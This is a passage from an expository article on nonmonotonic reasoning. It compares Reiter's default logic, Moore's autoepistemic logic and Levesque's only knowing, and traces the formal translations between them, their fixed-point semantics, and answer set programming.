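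The first logic also fails to derive MP from M(P ∧ Q). If it is consistent that Tweety flies and sings, it should be consistent that Tweety flies. Moore explained this failure by observing that the logic still allows L to mean "derivable in at most n steps", for some fixed n. Suppose the reasoner can derive "Tweety does not fly" in exactly n steps and needs one more to derive "Tweety does not fly or does not sing". Then M(Flies ∧ Sings) is true because he has not ruled out that Tweety flies and sings, but M Flies is false because he has ruled out that Tweety flies. McDermott and Doyle wanted a notion of consistency that did not depend on the length of a derivation, but their definition did not enforce this.

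### How nonmonotonic S5 collapses

McDermott tried to repair the logic in 1982 by giving the reasoner more powerful means of derivation. He added the rule of necessitation, "from P, derive LP", together with the axioms of T, S4 or S5. Marek and Truszczyński, in *Modal logic for default reasoning*, describe the general pattern. For any modal logic S, one can define a nonmonotonic version by the equation

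E = Thₛ(A ∪ {¬LP : P ∉ E}),

where Thₛ gives everything derivable in S. The reasoner again assumes only what he does not believe, and S has to provide the rest.

S5 has the most complete account of introspection, so it seemed the natural choice. But McDermott found that nonmonotonic S5 has exactly the same theorems as ordinary S5, so adding premises never removes a theorem. Moore attributed this to axiom T, which, used as a premise, lets any belief support itself.

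Suppose that a reasoner guesses that he will believe some formula Q, for which he has no evidence. The derivation that justifies Q has four steps:

1. If he believes Q, he also believes LQ, so if his beliefs are consistent he does not believe ¬LQ.
2. He may assume that he does not believe whatever he does not believe. So he assumes ¬L¬LQ.
3. Axiom 5 says that ¬LQ implies L¬LQ. Equivalently, ¬L¬LQ implies LQ, so he derives LQ.
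4. Axiom T says that LQ implies Q, so he derives Q.

He has derived Q from nothing more than his guess that he would believe it.

The same derivation works for a whole set of beliefs. Let B be any nonempty set of worlds throughout which the premises are true, and let E be the set of formulas true at every world in B. The reasoner can derive every formula Q in E by the four steps above. He cannot derive anything outside E, because his premises, his assumptions and the axioms of S5 are all true throughout B. E therefore satisfies the equation. The formulas that belong to every such E are those true throughout every such B, and these are just the ordinary consequences of the premises in S5.

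With the premises Bird and (Bird ∧ M Flies) → Flies, one permitted set of beliefs contains Flies. Another contains ¬Flies, although nothing in the premises suggests that Tweety is flightless. If Tweety is flightless in every world the reasoner's beliefs allow, M Flies is false, so the default is true but has no effect. An observer who knows only the premises therefore cannot conclude that the reasoner believes Tweety flies. As Moore put it, "an agent who assumes that he is infallible is liable to believe anything".

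Moore's reasoner also believes LP → P for every P, but he derives it only from P or from ¬LP, so the belief gives him no reason to believe P. The man who was certain he had locked his door had one instance of LP → P as a premise, and axiom T makes every instance a premise.

McDermott suggested retreating to S4, which keeps T and drops 5. This blocks the third step, but Moore thought it was the wrong fix, because axiom 5 is true of an ideal believer and axiom T may not be. McDermott himself had doubts about T, but found it hard to imagine another way to relate provability to truth. Moore replied that if L means belief, there is no reason to expect LP and P to be connected. He recommended keeping 5 and dropping T, which gives weak S5.

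Grigori Shvarts later proved that this choice leads back to Moore's own logic. As Marek and Truszczyński report, when S is K45, the consistent solutions of the general equation are exactly the consistent stable expansions. Moore's extra assumptions are unnecessary in that case because the first three steps above already provide LQ for every Q that the reasoner believes. Moore had already shown that adding K, 4 and 5 as premises in autoepistemic logic changes none of its expansions.

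Marek and Truszczyński preferred a weaker logic that has necessitation but none of the four axioms. Without axiom 5, a reasoner has to derive P before he can derive LP, so the premise LP → P no longer supports a belief in P. He needs independent grounds for what he believes, whereas K45 only requires him to be right about what he believes. In Moore's view, having to derive P first brings L closer to "justified belief" than to simple belief.

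### Possibilities that do not add up

LP and LQ together imply L(P ∧ Q), because if P and Q are each true at every world in B, then so is P ∧ Q. But MP and MQ do not imply M(P ∧ Q), because P and Q may be true only at different worlds in B. For example, before a person looks at a tossed coin, their beliefs are consistent with its having landed heads and with its having landed tails, but not with both at once.

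This matters for default logic because Reiter tests each justification separately. Delgrande and Schaub, in *Expressing Default Logic Variants in Default Logic*, illustrate this with a theory that has no facts and two rules, : MB / C and : M¬B / D. B and ¬B are each consistent with C and D, so both rules apply and the only extension is Th({C, D}), even though B and ¬B cannot both be true.

A semi-normal rule may rely on an assumption that never becomes a belief. This cannot happen with normal rules, because each justification becomes a belief as soon as the reasoner applies its rule.

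Poole, in *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning*, gives an example in which this leads to a bad conclusion. People's left arms are usable by default, but a broken left arm is an exception, and the same goes for right arms. The rules are

: M(UsableLeft ∧ ¬BrokenLeft) / UsableLeft

: M(UsableRight ∧ ¬BrokenRight) / UsableRight.

Someone remembers seeing Matt with a broken arm but not which arm it was, so the only fact is BrokenLeft ∨ BrokenRight. The theory has one extension, which allows worlds where only his left arm is broken, only his right arm is broken, or both are. Both arms are usable in all three kinds of world.

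| Left arm | Right arm | Left arm usable and not broken? | Right arm usable and not broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| broken | not broken | no | yes |
| not broken | broken | yes | no |
| broken | broken | no | no |

Each of the last two columns contains a "yes", so each justification passes its test, but no row has a "yes" in both. The first rule relies on the left arm not being broken. If that assumption is correct, the right arm is broken, and the second rule should not apply. Poole called the result "definitely a bug". The reasoner has made an assumption about the left arm without considering what else follows from it.

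Autoepistemic logic gives the same result if the default for each arm is that it is usable unless the reasoner believes it is unusable or broken. He believes that one arm or the other is broken, but does not believe of either arm in particular that it is broken. L(P ∨ Q) does not imply LP ∨ LQ, so neither exception blocks its default.

If we add to the facts that broken arms are unusable, the reasoner can no longer conclude that both arms are usable, and there are two extensions, each with one usable arm. But this defence of default logic only works for exceptions that make the default's conclusion false. A person with a cracked bone may still be able to use the arm, so "broken arms are unusable" may not be a fact. Often an exception is only a reason not to make the usual assumption. The semi-normal rules that Reiter and Criscuolo proposed for Quakers and Republicans use exceptions of this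 kind. Suppose that Ann and Beth are both Quakers and that one of them is a Republican, but we do not know which. Under these rules, we conclude that both are pacifists, although the rules were meant to avoid assuming this about a Republican Quaker.

Several variants of default logic test justifications jointly. In constrained default logic, which Torsten Schaub introduced in 1992, an extension has two parts, a set of beliefs E and a set C that also includes the assumptions behind them. A rule applies only if its justification and consequent are together consistent with C. If the reasoner applies the rule about Matt's left arm, C contains ¬BrokenLeft and therefore BrokenRight, which blocks the other rule. This gives two extensions, each with a different usable arm, and the sceptical conclusion is that at least one arm is usable. The reasoner does not have to believe that the arm assumed to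 be usable is unbroken, because that assumption is in C but not in E.

Rational default logic also tests the justifications together, but leaves the new rule's consequent out of the test. Brewka's cumulative default logic labels each belief with the assumptions it depends on and requires all the assumptions in an extension to be consistent with one another. Łukaszewicz's justified default logic checks the recorded assumptions one at a time, so it still yields the conclusion that both of Matt's arms are usable.

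However, testing justifications jointly is not always right. Suppose someone follows the rules "if it may rain, take an umbrella" and "if it may stay dry, take sunglasses". These have the same form as Delgrande and Schaub's pair, and a sensible person who does not know the weather takes both, but constrained default logic would make him choose between them. Reiter's M does not distinguish a possibility that he prepares for, such as rain, from an assumption that must be true for a rule to be appropriate, such as "the left arm is not broken".

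Delgrande and Schaub showed that joint testing is possible without abandoning Reiter's definition. They translated theories in all four variants into ordinary default theories whose extensions correspond one to one with those of the originals. They also translated Reiter's logic into rational default logic, but they say that the other three variants cannot express it. Reiter's way of testing justifications is therefore the more flexible starting point, although people who write semi-normal rules without such a translation may get conclusions they did not intend.

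### Worlds ordered by how normal they are

The box and the diamond can also represent defaults without referring to anyone's beliefs. Boutilier (1990), in *Conditional Logics of Normality as Modal Systems*, orders worlds by how normal they are. The formula □P is true at a world when P is true at every world that is at least as normal. The conditional A ⇒ B, read "A normally implies B", is true when B holds in the most normal worlds where A holds.

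Suppose there are three worlds. In the most normal one Tweety is a flying robin, in the next he is a flightless penguin, and in the least normal he is a flying penguin. Tweety flies in the most normal world where he is a bird, so Bird ⇒ Flies is true. He does not fly in the most normal world where he is a penguin, so Penguin ⇒ ¬Flies is also true. Both defaults hold even though every penguin is a bird, and neither needs a list of exceptions.

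One can express such a conditional using only boxes and diamonds. Bird ⇒ Flies becomes

□(Bird → ◇(Bird ∧ □(Bird → Flies))).

For every world w where Tweety is a bird, there is a world v, at least as normal as w, where he is also a bird. In every world at least as normal as v, Tweety flies if he is a bird.

Boutilier showed that the logics in this framework are equivalent to extensions of S4, and that two existing conditional logics for defaults are equivalent to fragments of these logics. Axiom T, which can fail for belief, holds for normality because every world is at least as normal as itself. Axiom 5, which holds for ideal belief, can fail for normality. □Flies is false in the world where Tweety is a flightless penguin, because Tweety does not fly there. Axiom 5 would then require □Flies to be false in the more normal world where Tweety is a robin, but it is true in that world.

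The injured sparrow that the aviary keeper overlooked makes the autoepistemic reading of "birds fly" false, but "birds here normally fly" can still be true. Normality therefore fits the prototypical sense of "birds fly" better than the belief and consistency operators L and M, which fit the inference about the older brother.

*Preferential Accessibility and Preferred Worlds* applies the ordering to the links between worlds rather than to the worlds themselves, and uses it to interpret "defeasible necessity", a form of necessity that tolerates exceptions.

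Bird ⇒ Flies and the fact that Tweety is a bird do not imply that Tweety flies, because the actual world may be one of the less normal ones. To conclude that Tweety flies, a reasoner has to assume that the actual world is as normal as the known facts allow. When he learns that Tweety is a penguin, he keeps both conditionals but gives up the assumption that he is in one of the most normal bird-worlds.

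## Is default logic also about one's own beliefs?

Moore criticised McDermott and Doyle for treating statements about a reasoner's beliefs as statements about what is usually the case. He did not mention Reiter, but default rules also depend on what the reasoner believes, so the same criticism might apply to them. Whether it does depends partly on the mathematical question of whether a default rule is just an autoepistemic premise in another notation. Konolige (1987), in *On the Relation Between Default Theories and Autoepistemic Logic*, translated default theories into autoepistemic logic and, more surprisingly, autoepistemic theories into default logic, and concluded that the two systems were formally equivalent.

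### Konolige's translation

The translation leaves the facts in W as they are. It turns the rule α : Mβ / γ into the premise

Lα ∧ ¬L¬β → γ,

which means "if I believe α and do not believe ¬β, then γ is true". A rule with several justifications gets one such condition for each. The rule about birds becomes L Bird ∧ ¬L¬Flies → Flies. In the other direction, a premise of the form Lα ∧ ¬Lβ → γ becomes the rule α : M¬β / γ.

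The translation works perfectly for rules without a prerequisite, which become premises of the form ¬L¬β → γ. Once the autoepistemic reasoner has guessed what he will believe, this premise gives him γ if the guess does not contain ¬β, and otherwise gives him nothing. Reiter's reasoner keeps the rule : Mβ / γ under the same condition and otherwise crosses it out. Both reasoners therefore derive the same objective beliefs from the same guess.

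The trouble comes from prerequisites. The rule P : / P has no justification and lets the reasoner conclude P once he has derived P. It can never add anything, so without any facts the only extension is Th(∅). But its translation, LP → P, has two expansions, and in one of them the reasoner believes P only because he believes P. Adding a justification does not help. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, in *Uniform semantic treatment of default and autoepistemic logics*, give the example P : MQ / P, whose translation also has a second expansion that contains P.

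Nobody needs a rule from P to P, but sensible rules can form a circle that has the same effect. Where there is smoke there is usually fire, and where there is fire there is usually smoke:

Smoke : M Fire / Fire

Fire : M Smoke / Smoke.

Without any facts, Reiter's reasoner cannot apply either rule, so he does not conclude that there is smoke or fire. The translated premises have a second expansion in which he believes there are both, and each belief is his reason for the other.

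The two logics disagree because Reiter's operator Γ treats a rule's prerequisite and its justification differently. The reasoner has to derive the prerequisite, but the justification only has to be consistent with his guess. Konolige's translation expresses both conditions with L, and Moore's definition checks every formula LP against the guess, including the one for the prerequisite.

In the 1988 journal version, Konolige dealt with this by counting only the strongly grounded expansions. In effect, the reasoner first deletes every premise that has a condition ¬Lβ where his guess contains β, just as Reiter's reasoner crosses out rules. He must then derive all his beliefs from the remaining premises, and he may not use LP until he has derived P. In the smoke and fire example, he can derive neither belief, so only the expansion without either one counts. Konolige published a correction to the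 paper in 1989.

Strong groundedness depends, awkwardly, on how one writes the premises, as Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński pointed out. For example, the premise P is equivalent in propositional logic to the pair {LP → P, ¬LP → P}, because either LP or ¬LP must be true. A reasoner with the premise P believes P, but a reasoner with the pair has no strongly grounded expansion. If he guesses that he believes P, he deletes ¬LP → P and cannot derive P from what is left. If he guesses that he doesn't believe P, he derives P, which contradicts his guess.

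### Why no translation works rule by rule

Another option is to keep Moore's expansions and look for a better translation. One could drop the L from the prerequisite and write α ∧ ¬L¬β → γ. The reasoner would then need to derive Smoke before using it, so beliefs could no longer support each other in a circle. However, he could argue by cases. Suppose someone tells him that there is smoke or fire, but not which. If there is smoke, there is fire, and if there is fire, there is smoke, so he concludes that both are present. Reiter's reasoner cannot draw this conclusion because he has derived neither prerequisite, and his only extension is Th({Smoke ∨ Fire}).

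Gottlob (1995), in *Translating Default Logic into Standard Autoepistemic Logic*, proved that no modular translation exists. A modular translation leaves the facts unchanged and replaces the rules with a set of premises that doesn't depend on the facts. The two rules about smoke and fire show why this is impossible, at least if the translation adds no new vocabulary. Suppose some set of premises T could replace the two rules.

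1. If the only fact is Smoke, the default theory has one extension, Th({Smoke, Fire}). So {Smoke} ∪ T must have an expansion E with exactly these objective beliefs. Let I(E) be the set of all true statements about what a reasoner with the beliefs E does and does not believe. Fire follows from Smoke, T and I(E), and therefore Smoke → Fire follows from T and I(E).
2. If the only fact is Fire, the extension is the same. Stable theories with the same objective formulas are identical, so E is also an expansion of {Fire} ∪ T. Therefore Fire → Smoke follows from T and I(E).
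3. If the only fact is Smoke ∨ Fire, then T and I(E) together imply both Smoke and Fire, by cases. Everything in E follows, and nothing else does, because Smoke ∨ Fire is weaker than Smoke. So E is also an expansion of {Smoke ∨ Fire} ∪ T.
4. But with this fact, the default theory has no extension that contains Smoke and Fire. So T does not give the right results.

Gottlob also found a translation that works and takes polynomial time. It goes through the weak modal logic that Marek and Truszczyński preferred, and it uses the fact that autoepistemic premises can refer to the reasoner's own beliefs. The translation is not modular, so someone who learns a new fact cannot just add it to the translated premises and may have to translate the whole theory again.

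He concluded that autoepistemic logic is strictly more expressive than default logic. The theory {LP → P} illustrates the difference. It has two expansions, and the objective beliefs in one are a proper subset of those in the other. No extension of a default theory is a proper subset of another extension of the same theory, so no default theory in the same vocabulary can have these two belief sets as its extensions. According to *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics*, Tomi Janhunen later found a translation from autoepistemic logic into default logic. Any such translation has to add vocabulary or match the belief sets less exactly.

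### Four kinds of fixed point

Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński kept both Konolige's translation and Moore's expansions, but argued that people had been comparing the wrong fixed points. Default logic's extensions and autoepistemic logic's expansions are different kinds of fixed point, and each logic has both kinds.

They began with a reasoner who labels each world as possible, impossible or undecided. For an objective sentence P, LP is true if P is true at every world he has not labelled impossible, false if P is false at some world he has labelled possible, and undecided otherwise. An operator then relabels each world as possible if all the premises are true there, impossible if at least one is false there, and undecided otherwise. A labelling with no undecided worlds that the operator leaves unchanged is a solution of Moore's equation for B.

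This operator yields four ways to arrive at a set of beliefs:

- **Kripke–Kleene.** The reasoner starts with every world undecided and applies the operator until nothing changes.
- **Moore's expansions.** He guesses a label for every world, leaving none undecided, and checks that the operator returns the same labels.
- **Stable extensions.** He guesses what he will believe, but relies on the guess only to establish what he does *not* believe. He starts from all the worlds, and has to derive every belief by ruling worlds out.
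- **Well-founded.** He starts with every world undecided, as in the first method. When he gets stuck, he may label a group of undecided worlds possible, provided that all the premises are then true at each of them.

The premises {P, ¬LP → Q, LQ → Q} show how much the choice matters. There are four worlds, and P is true at only two of them, one where Q is true and one where Q is false.

With the Kripke–Kleene method, the reasoner first rules out the two worlds where P is false. The world where P and Q are both true satisfies all three premises whatever he believes, so it is possible. This leaves the world where P is true and Q is false. P is true at every world he has not ruled out, so LP is true and the second premise gives no reason to exclude this world. The third premise excludes it only if he believes Q, but he can't believe Q until he has excluded this world. He therefore stops without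 deciding whether it is possible.

The well-founded method lets him continue. He labels the last world possible, which makes LQ false. All three premises are then true there, so the assumption was permissible. He ends up believing P and having no opinion about Q.

Moore's method allows either label for the last world. If he guesses that it is possible, LQ is false and the world satisfies the premises. If he guesses that it is impossible, LQ is true and the world violates the third premise. So one expansion lacks Q and another contains it.

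To test the second guess with the stable method, he again starts from all four worlds. According to the guess he believes P, so he cannot use the second premise to derive Q. He rules out the two worlds where P is false but cannot use the third premise, because he has not yet derived Q. He ends with two worlds instead of the one he guessed, so he rejects the guess. The first guess passes the test. Reiter's definition gives the same result for the corresponding default theory, which has the fact P and the rules : M¬P / Q and Q : / Q. The fact P blocks the first rule, and the second never applies, so the only extension is Th({P}).

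| Default logic | Autoepistemic logic | What the reasoner assumes | Result for the three premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke–Kleene extension | Kripke–Kleene extension | nothing | believes P, undecided whether he believes Q |
| weak extension | Moore's expansion | a complete guess | P only, or both P and Q |
| Reiter's extension | stable extension | what he does not believe | P only |
| well-founded extension | well-founded extension | ignorance, when he gets stuck | P only |

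Default logic has a similar operator. Denecker and colleagues proved that the operator for a default theory is identical to the operator for its Konolige translation, so the translation is exact within each row of the table. It had seemed to fail because people compared Reiter's extensions, in the third row, with Moore's expansions, in the second. Weak extensions, which Marek and Truszczyński introduced in 1989, are what default logic gives if the reasoner may also take prerequisites from his guess. The result of Denecker and colleagues does not conflict with Gottlob's theorem, which concerns translations from the third row into the second.

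A logic with two belief operators shows the difference in its notation. *Implementing Default and Autoepistemic Logics via the Logic of GK* (2014) uses a system by Fangzhen Lin and Yoav Shoham in which K stands for what the reasoner knows and A for what he assumes. The default rule α : Mβ / γ becomes Kα ∧ ¬A¬β → Kγ. For any given assumptions, the reasoner must know as little as possible, and what he knows must then match what he assumes. Replacing Kα with Aα would give Moore's expansions.

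Every stable extension is a minimal expansion, meaning that no other expansion has fewer objective beliefs. The converse does not hold. For example, the premises {¬LP → Q, LP → P} have two minimal expansions, one with P and one with Q, but only the one with Q is a stable extension.

The alignment also has a practical benefit. The Kripke–Kleene and well-founded methods never require a guess about the whole set of beliefs, and their results are easier to compute than extensions or expansions if some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true. If the well-founded method leaves no world undecided, its result is the only stable extension. Otherwise, its conclusions still hold in every stable extension, so a program can use them to narrow the search for those extensions. However, the well-founded method establishes little when rules conflict. For {¬LP → Q, ¬LQ → P}, it establishes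 only that the world where P and Q are both true is possible, while the stable method gives one extension with P and another with Q.

The objection to Konolige's repair also partly applies to stable extensions. The single premise LP ∨ ¬LP → P is equivalent to P, because its condition is a tautology, but it has no stable extension. While LP is undecided, so is LP ∨ ¬LP, so the reasoner cannot use the premise. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński have another version of the operator that recognises such tautologies, but reasoning with it is computationally harder. They knew of no reasonable theory in the literature for which the difference mattered.

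### What a default rule claims

Reiter took "Most birds can fly" to mean that one should infer that a bird can fly "in the absence of any information to the contrary". In *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, the same three logicians argue that he thereby replaced the statement "most A's are B's" with a different one, "an A that can consistently be taken to be a B is a B". The original statement is only about A's and B's, while the new one is also about the information that the reasoner has, which makes it autoepistemic.

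Either statement can be true without the other. A single exception unknown to the reasoner, such as the injured sparrow in the aviary, makes the second false but not the first. If few A's are B's but the reasoner knows every exception, as in the penguin house, only the second is true.

Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński think nobody extended Moore's criticism of McDermott and Doyle to Reiter partly because default logic and autoepistemic logic looked so different, and Gottlob's theorem seemed to confirm that they were. Konolige himself wrote that the two logics differed in motivation and formal character.

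The three agree that default rules express some of McCarthy's other kinds of default very well. In one of their examples, an airport customs database records a passenger's nationality only if the passenger is not American. The rule is

: M Nationality(x) = USA / Nationality(x) = USA.

This convention makes the autoepistemic statement true, because the database would list any passenger who was an exception. It does not matter what proportion of passengers are American. If the database lacks an entry for a Belgian, a clerk has made a mistake, and one can correct it without reconsidering the rule. A policy that departmental meetings take place on Wednesdays at noon works in a similar way:

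: M Time(meeting) = Wednesday noon / Time(meeting) = Wednesday noon.

The second rule also requires that announcements of exceptions reach everyone. If a professor misses an email about a change of time, the policy is still in force, but "the meeting is at noon on Wednesday unless I have information to the contrary" is false when the professor says it.

A defender of Reiter could reply that a default rule makes no claim, so it cannot be false. Reiter's formulation ends with an instruction to infer something, and he and Criscuolo treated defaults as rules of inference that are not among the reasoner's beliefs. A policy of inferring that birds fly may be good even if it occasionally leads to a mistake. This reply fits Reiter's wording better than the autoepistemic statement does. The exact match between the two formal systems does not refute it, since the same mathematics can describe both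 a policy and a statement.

But default logic gives results that are hard to explain as a cautious policy. Suppose a reasoner learns the names of a thousand birds and nothing else about them. He concludes that each one flies and, because extensions are deductively closed, that all thousand do. Someone who believes only that most birds fly would expect a few of them to be flightless. The reasoner behaves as if he believed that every bird flies unless he has information to the contrary.

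The defender could also object that default rules should not have been compared with "most A's are B's". Reiter and Criscuolo wanted them to express what is typical, not what is statistically common, and Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński acknowledge that other writers use "default" more broadly than they do. This objection does not help much, because the injured sparrow refutes the autoepistemic statement but is consistent with "typically birds fly", just as it is with "most birds fly".

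It may be better to accept that default logic is about one's own beliefs and deny that this is a criticism. "Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning and a Good One, Too" argues that default logic captures Moore's idea of autoepistemic reasoning better than Moore's own logic, because default logic does not allow beliefs to support themselves. The paper also argues that default logic is useful for writing rules of inference, including rules about what is usual. For rules of that kind, a human expert has to decide which inferences the defaults justify, write a rule for each, and adjust the justifications whenever rules conflict.

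Their preference for Reiter depends on reading LP as "P follows from this theory". If LP instead describes what a person believes, self-support can be appropriate, as it was for the nervous speaker. Their own example is a placebo, which can help a patient by making her believe she is getting better.

### Only knowing

In Moore's logic, the reasoner's premises are everything he has to go on, but no premise states this. The philosopher and computer scientist Hector Levesque made the assumption explicit in *All I know* (1990). He added an operator O, where OA means that A is *all* the reasoner believes. LA allows him to have other, unrelated beliefs, but OA does not. The definition uses Moore's equation, with A as the only premise and B as the set of worlds the reasoner considers possible:

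OA is true at B when B = {w : A is true at w, with L evaluated at B}.

So OA is true of a reasoner exactly when his set of worlds is an expansion of A.

Let A be the conjunction of Bird and (Bird ∧ ¬L¬Flies) → Flies, and suppose OA is true. If the reasoner believed ¬Flies, the default would be true at every world, so B would contain all the worlds where Bird is true. Tweety flies in some of these, so the reasoner would not believe ¬Flies, which is a contradiction. The reasoner therefore does not believe ¬Flies, so the default applies at every world in B and the reasoner believes Flies. This proves, without guesses or fixed points, that OA → L Flies is always true.

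Levesque's logic is monotonic. If the reasoner learns that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, OA → L Flies is still true, but OA is now false, because A is no longer all he believes. A different implication now applies, from O of the longer list of premises to L¬Flies. Learning this therefore removes a premise as well as adding some, as Moore said of the older brother case, but here the removed premise, OA, covers everything the reasoner believed.

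Levesque defined O using an operator N, where NA means that A is true at every world outside B. OA is then short for LA ∧ N¬A. Halpern and Lakemeyer discuss his axioms in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing*. The axioms give L and N the usual laws of introspective belief and add one that connects them. By this last axiom, a sentence without L or N that could be false cannot be true at every world inside B and also at every world outside it, because together these are all the worlds. For propositional logic with infinitely many simple sentences, the axioms are enough to prove every valid sentence, but with quantifiers they are not.

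Halpern and Lakemeyer wanted to extend the logic to reasoning about other people. For example, if all Jack knows about Jill is that she knows Tweety is a bird and that birds typically fly, he may want to conclude that Jill knows Tweety flies. They found suitable axioms but considered the corresponding semantics unnatural. *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* (2010) proposed a more natural semantics that also covers quantifiers. It also reports that Lakemeyer and Levesque adapted only knowing to default logic in 2005. Since different versions of the logic of only knowing can express Moore's definition or Reiter's, the logic does not determine which definition is correct.

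Halpern (1997), in *A Critical Reexamination of Default Logic, Autoepistemic Logic, and Only Knowing*, considered this kind of choice more generally. He wrote that after fifteen years of work on nonmonotonic logic, it was still far from clear how to use the various approaches to model a given problem. He returned to the original definitions by Reiter, Moore and Levesque, and to a different notion of only knowing that he had developed with Yoram Moses, and asked how well each captured the intuitions behind it. According to Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, he found gaps and ambiguities in the intuitions, which one could make precise in several nonequivalent ways.

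A theory whose only premise is LP illustrates the problem. LP means that the reasoner believes P, but it gives him no evidence for P. If believing P means that P follows from the theory, the theory is inconsistent, because P does not follow. If LP describes a person's beliefs, there is no obvious reason he could not believe P and nothing more, and Halpern and Moses's logic allows this. The phrase "this is all I know" does not determine which answer is right.

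Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński replied that the original logics look "predestined" once one is careful about what they are meant to express. Their own results only partly support this. They derive Reiter's and Moore's definitions systematically from one operator, so neither definition is likely to be an accident. But the same operator also yields two other kinds of belief set, and each of the four kinds has a second version that recognises tautologies about belief. They narrow these down by reading LP as "P follows from this theory", but even then they express no strong preference between well-founded and stable extensions.

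### Stable models and answer set programming

The same distinction between deriving a belief and guessing it also matters for computer programs. A logic program consists of rules such as "q if p and not r". In the programming language Prolog, the computer treats "not r" as true if it tries to prove r and fails. Gelfond's *On Stratified Autoepistemic Theories* (1987) proposed that "not r" means ¬Lr, "I do not believe r", so the example rule becomes p ∧ ¬Lr → q.

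Gelfond proved that this interpretation works well for stratified programs, whose rules can be arranged in layers so that a rule uses "not r" only if lower layers already determine whether r is true. The translation of such a program has exactly one expansion, which gives the same answers as the program's standard interpretation. The rules "q if not p" and "p if not q" cannot be arranged this way, and their translation has two expansions.

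In 1988 Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz introduced stable models, which also apply to programs that are not stratified. To test a guess about which simple sentences are true, one deletes every rule that contains "not r" for some r in the guess, and then deletes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. The guess is a stable model if it contains exactly the sentences that can be derived from the resulting rules. This is Reiter's test for an extension, restricted to simple sentences. The rule "q if p and not r" corresponds to the default rule P : M¬R / Q.

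Gelfond's translation leaves p without an L, whereas Konolige's would produce LP ∧ ¬LR → Q. For the program "p if p", Gelfond's version is the tautology P → P, which supports nothing, so p is false. Konolige's version is LP → P, which has a second expansion where p is true. Denecker and colleagues report that Gelfond's version gives the stable models of a program and Konolige's gives its supported models, which can include such circular beliefs. Gelfond can omit the L because the rules and facts of these programs never imply "smoke or fire" without implying one or the other, so the unwanted argument by cases cannot arise.

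Answer set programming developed from stable models in the late 1990s. A programmer describes a problem so that each stable model is a solution, such as a way to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Restricting the rules to simple sentences also makes computation easier, since deciding whether a simple sentence is true in every stable model of such a program is co-NP-complete, one level below sceptical consequence in default logic. Programs that find stable models have become fast enough for industrial scheduling and product configuration. *Implementing Default and Autoepistemic Logics via the Logic of GK* uses these programs to compute the extensions and expansions of the original logics.

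Answer set programming is probably the most widely used descendant of default logic, and researchers continue to develop its language and solvers such as clingo and DLV. Many of its applications involve conventions, policies and constraints that the programmer has chosen. For example, "a machine is free unless the schedule assigns it a job" is true if the schedule is complete. But whether "a bird flies unless I know that it doesn't" is true depends on how well the reasoner knows the birds.

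## Where default rules give too much or too little

Default rules that are sensible individually can together lead a reasoner to conclude too much or too little. The logic is at fault if people can reach the right answer from the same statements, but if people would need information that the rules leave out, the fault lies with whoever wrote them.

### Chains

Normal default rules form chains, because the consequent of one can be the prerequisite of the next. The standard example, from Reiter and Criscuolo, combines "Typically high school dropouts are adults" with "Typically adults are employed":

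Dropout(x) : M Adult(x) / Adult(x)

Adult(x) : M Employed(x) / Employed(x).

If the only fact is that John is a dropout, the first rule gives Adult(John) and the second then gives Employed(John). The theory has no other extension. Reiter and Criscuolo wanted to leave open whether John has a job.

The same thing happens when the first link is a hard fact. All 21-year-olds are adults and adults are typically married, so the reasoner concludes of any 21-year-old that he is married. But a logic that refused to form such chains would be worse, because it could not conclude that robins fly from "All robins are birds" and "Typically birds fly", which have the same form. People accept the chain about robins and reject the others because they know that age affects marriage and schooling affects employment. The fault lies with the person who wrote the rules without including this knowledge. Someone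 who knew nothing about the job prospects of dropouts would do well to guess that John has a job, since most adults do.

Reiter and Criscuolo's repair puts the missing knowledge into the second rule:

Adult(x) : M(¬Dropout(x) ∧ Employed(x)) / Employed(x).

John is a dropout, so the rule no longer applies to him, but it still applies to an adult whose schooling is unknown. Their alternative, which uses only normal rules as in the Quaker and Republican example, needs the extra default "Typically adults are not dropouts". The marriage example would need the default "Typically adults are not 21 years old". This is true, but they thought nobody was likely to write it down.

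### Penguins as a special case

In the earlier examples "penguins do not fly" was a hard fact. If it is only a default, the theory about Tweety has two rules:

Bird(x) : M Flies(x) / Flies(x)

Penguin(x) : M ¬Flies(x) / ¬Flies(x).

Suppose that Tweety is a penguin and all penguins are birds. The prerequisites of both rules hold, and whichever rule the reasoner applies first blocks the other. As with Nixon, there are two extensions, and in one of them Tweety flies. But nobody hesitates over Tweety as they might over Nixon, because the facts already given show that the rule about penguins is more specific and should win. The logic does not prefer that rule because, as *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* explains, a condition such as "it is consistent to assume that Tweety flies" is too general to take account of which class contains which.

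For conflicts of this form, Reiter and Criscuolo used the same repair as for dropouts. Their example was that Canadians are typically native English speakers but Quebecois, who are all Canadians, typically are not. Applied to Tweety, the repair changes the rule about birds to

Bird(x) : M(¬Penguin(x) ∧ Flies(x)) / Flies(x).

Now only the penguin rule applies to Tweety, and there is one extension. But the rule about birds is now semi-normal, so the theory may lose its guarantee of an extension when other such rules are added. The rule is also harder to maintain. Anyone who adds a default about ostriches has to edit the rule about birds again, and the same goes for emus and kiwis. Mott, in *Default non-monotonic logic*, preferred to stay with normal rules because more general rules "introduce much intricacy with rather little to show for it". He uses one rule to assume that a thing is not an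 ostrich and another to assume that a bird flies if it is not an ostrich. This keeps the guarantee, but each new exception still requires a change to the rule about birds.

Early programs that stored knowledge as a network of linked classes used a simpler method. An individual inherited a property if the path to it was shorter than any path to the opposite property. Suppose John is one link from "night student" and two from "student". Night students are typically not full-time and students typically are, so the program correctly concludes that John is not full-time. But path length is a poor measure of specificity. Adding the true but redundant link "John is a student" makes the two paths equally long, and the program can no longer reach that conclusion. Reiter and Criscuolo's own counterexample added hawks to the Quaker and Republican defaults. The program would conclude that a Quaker Republican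 is a pacifist only because the path to "not a pacifist" goes through "hawk" and is therefore longer.

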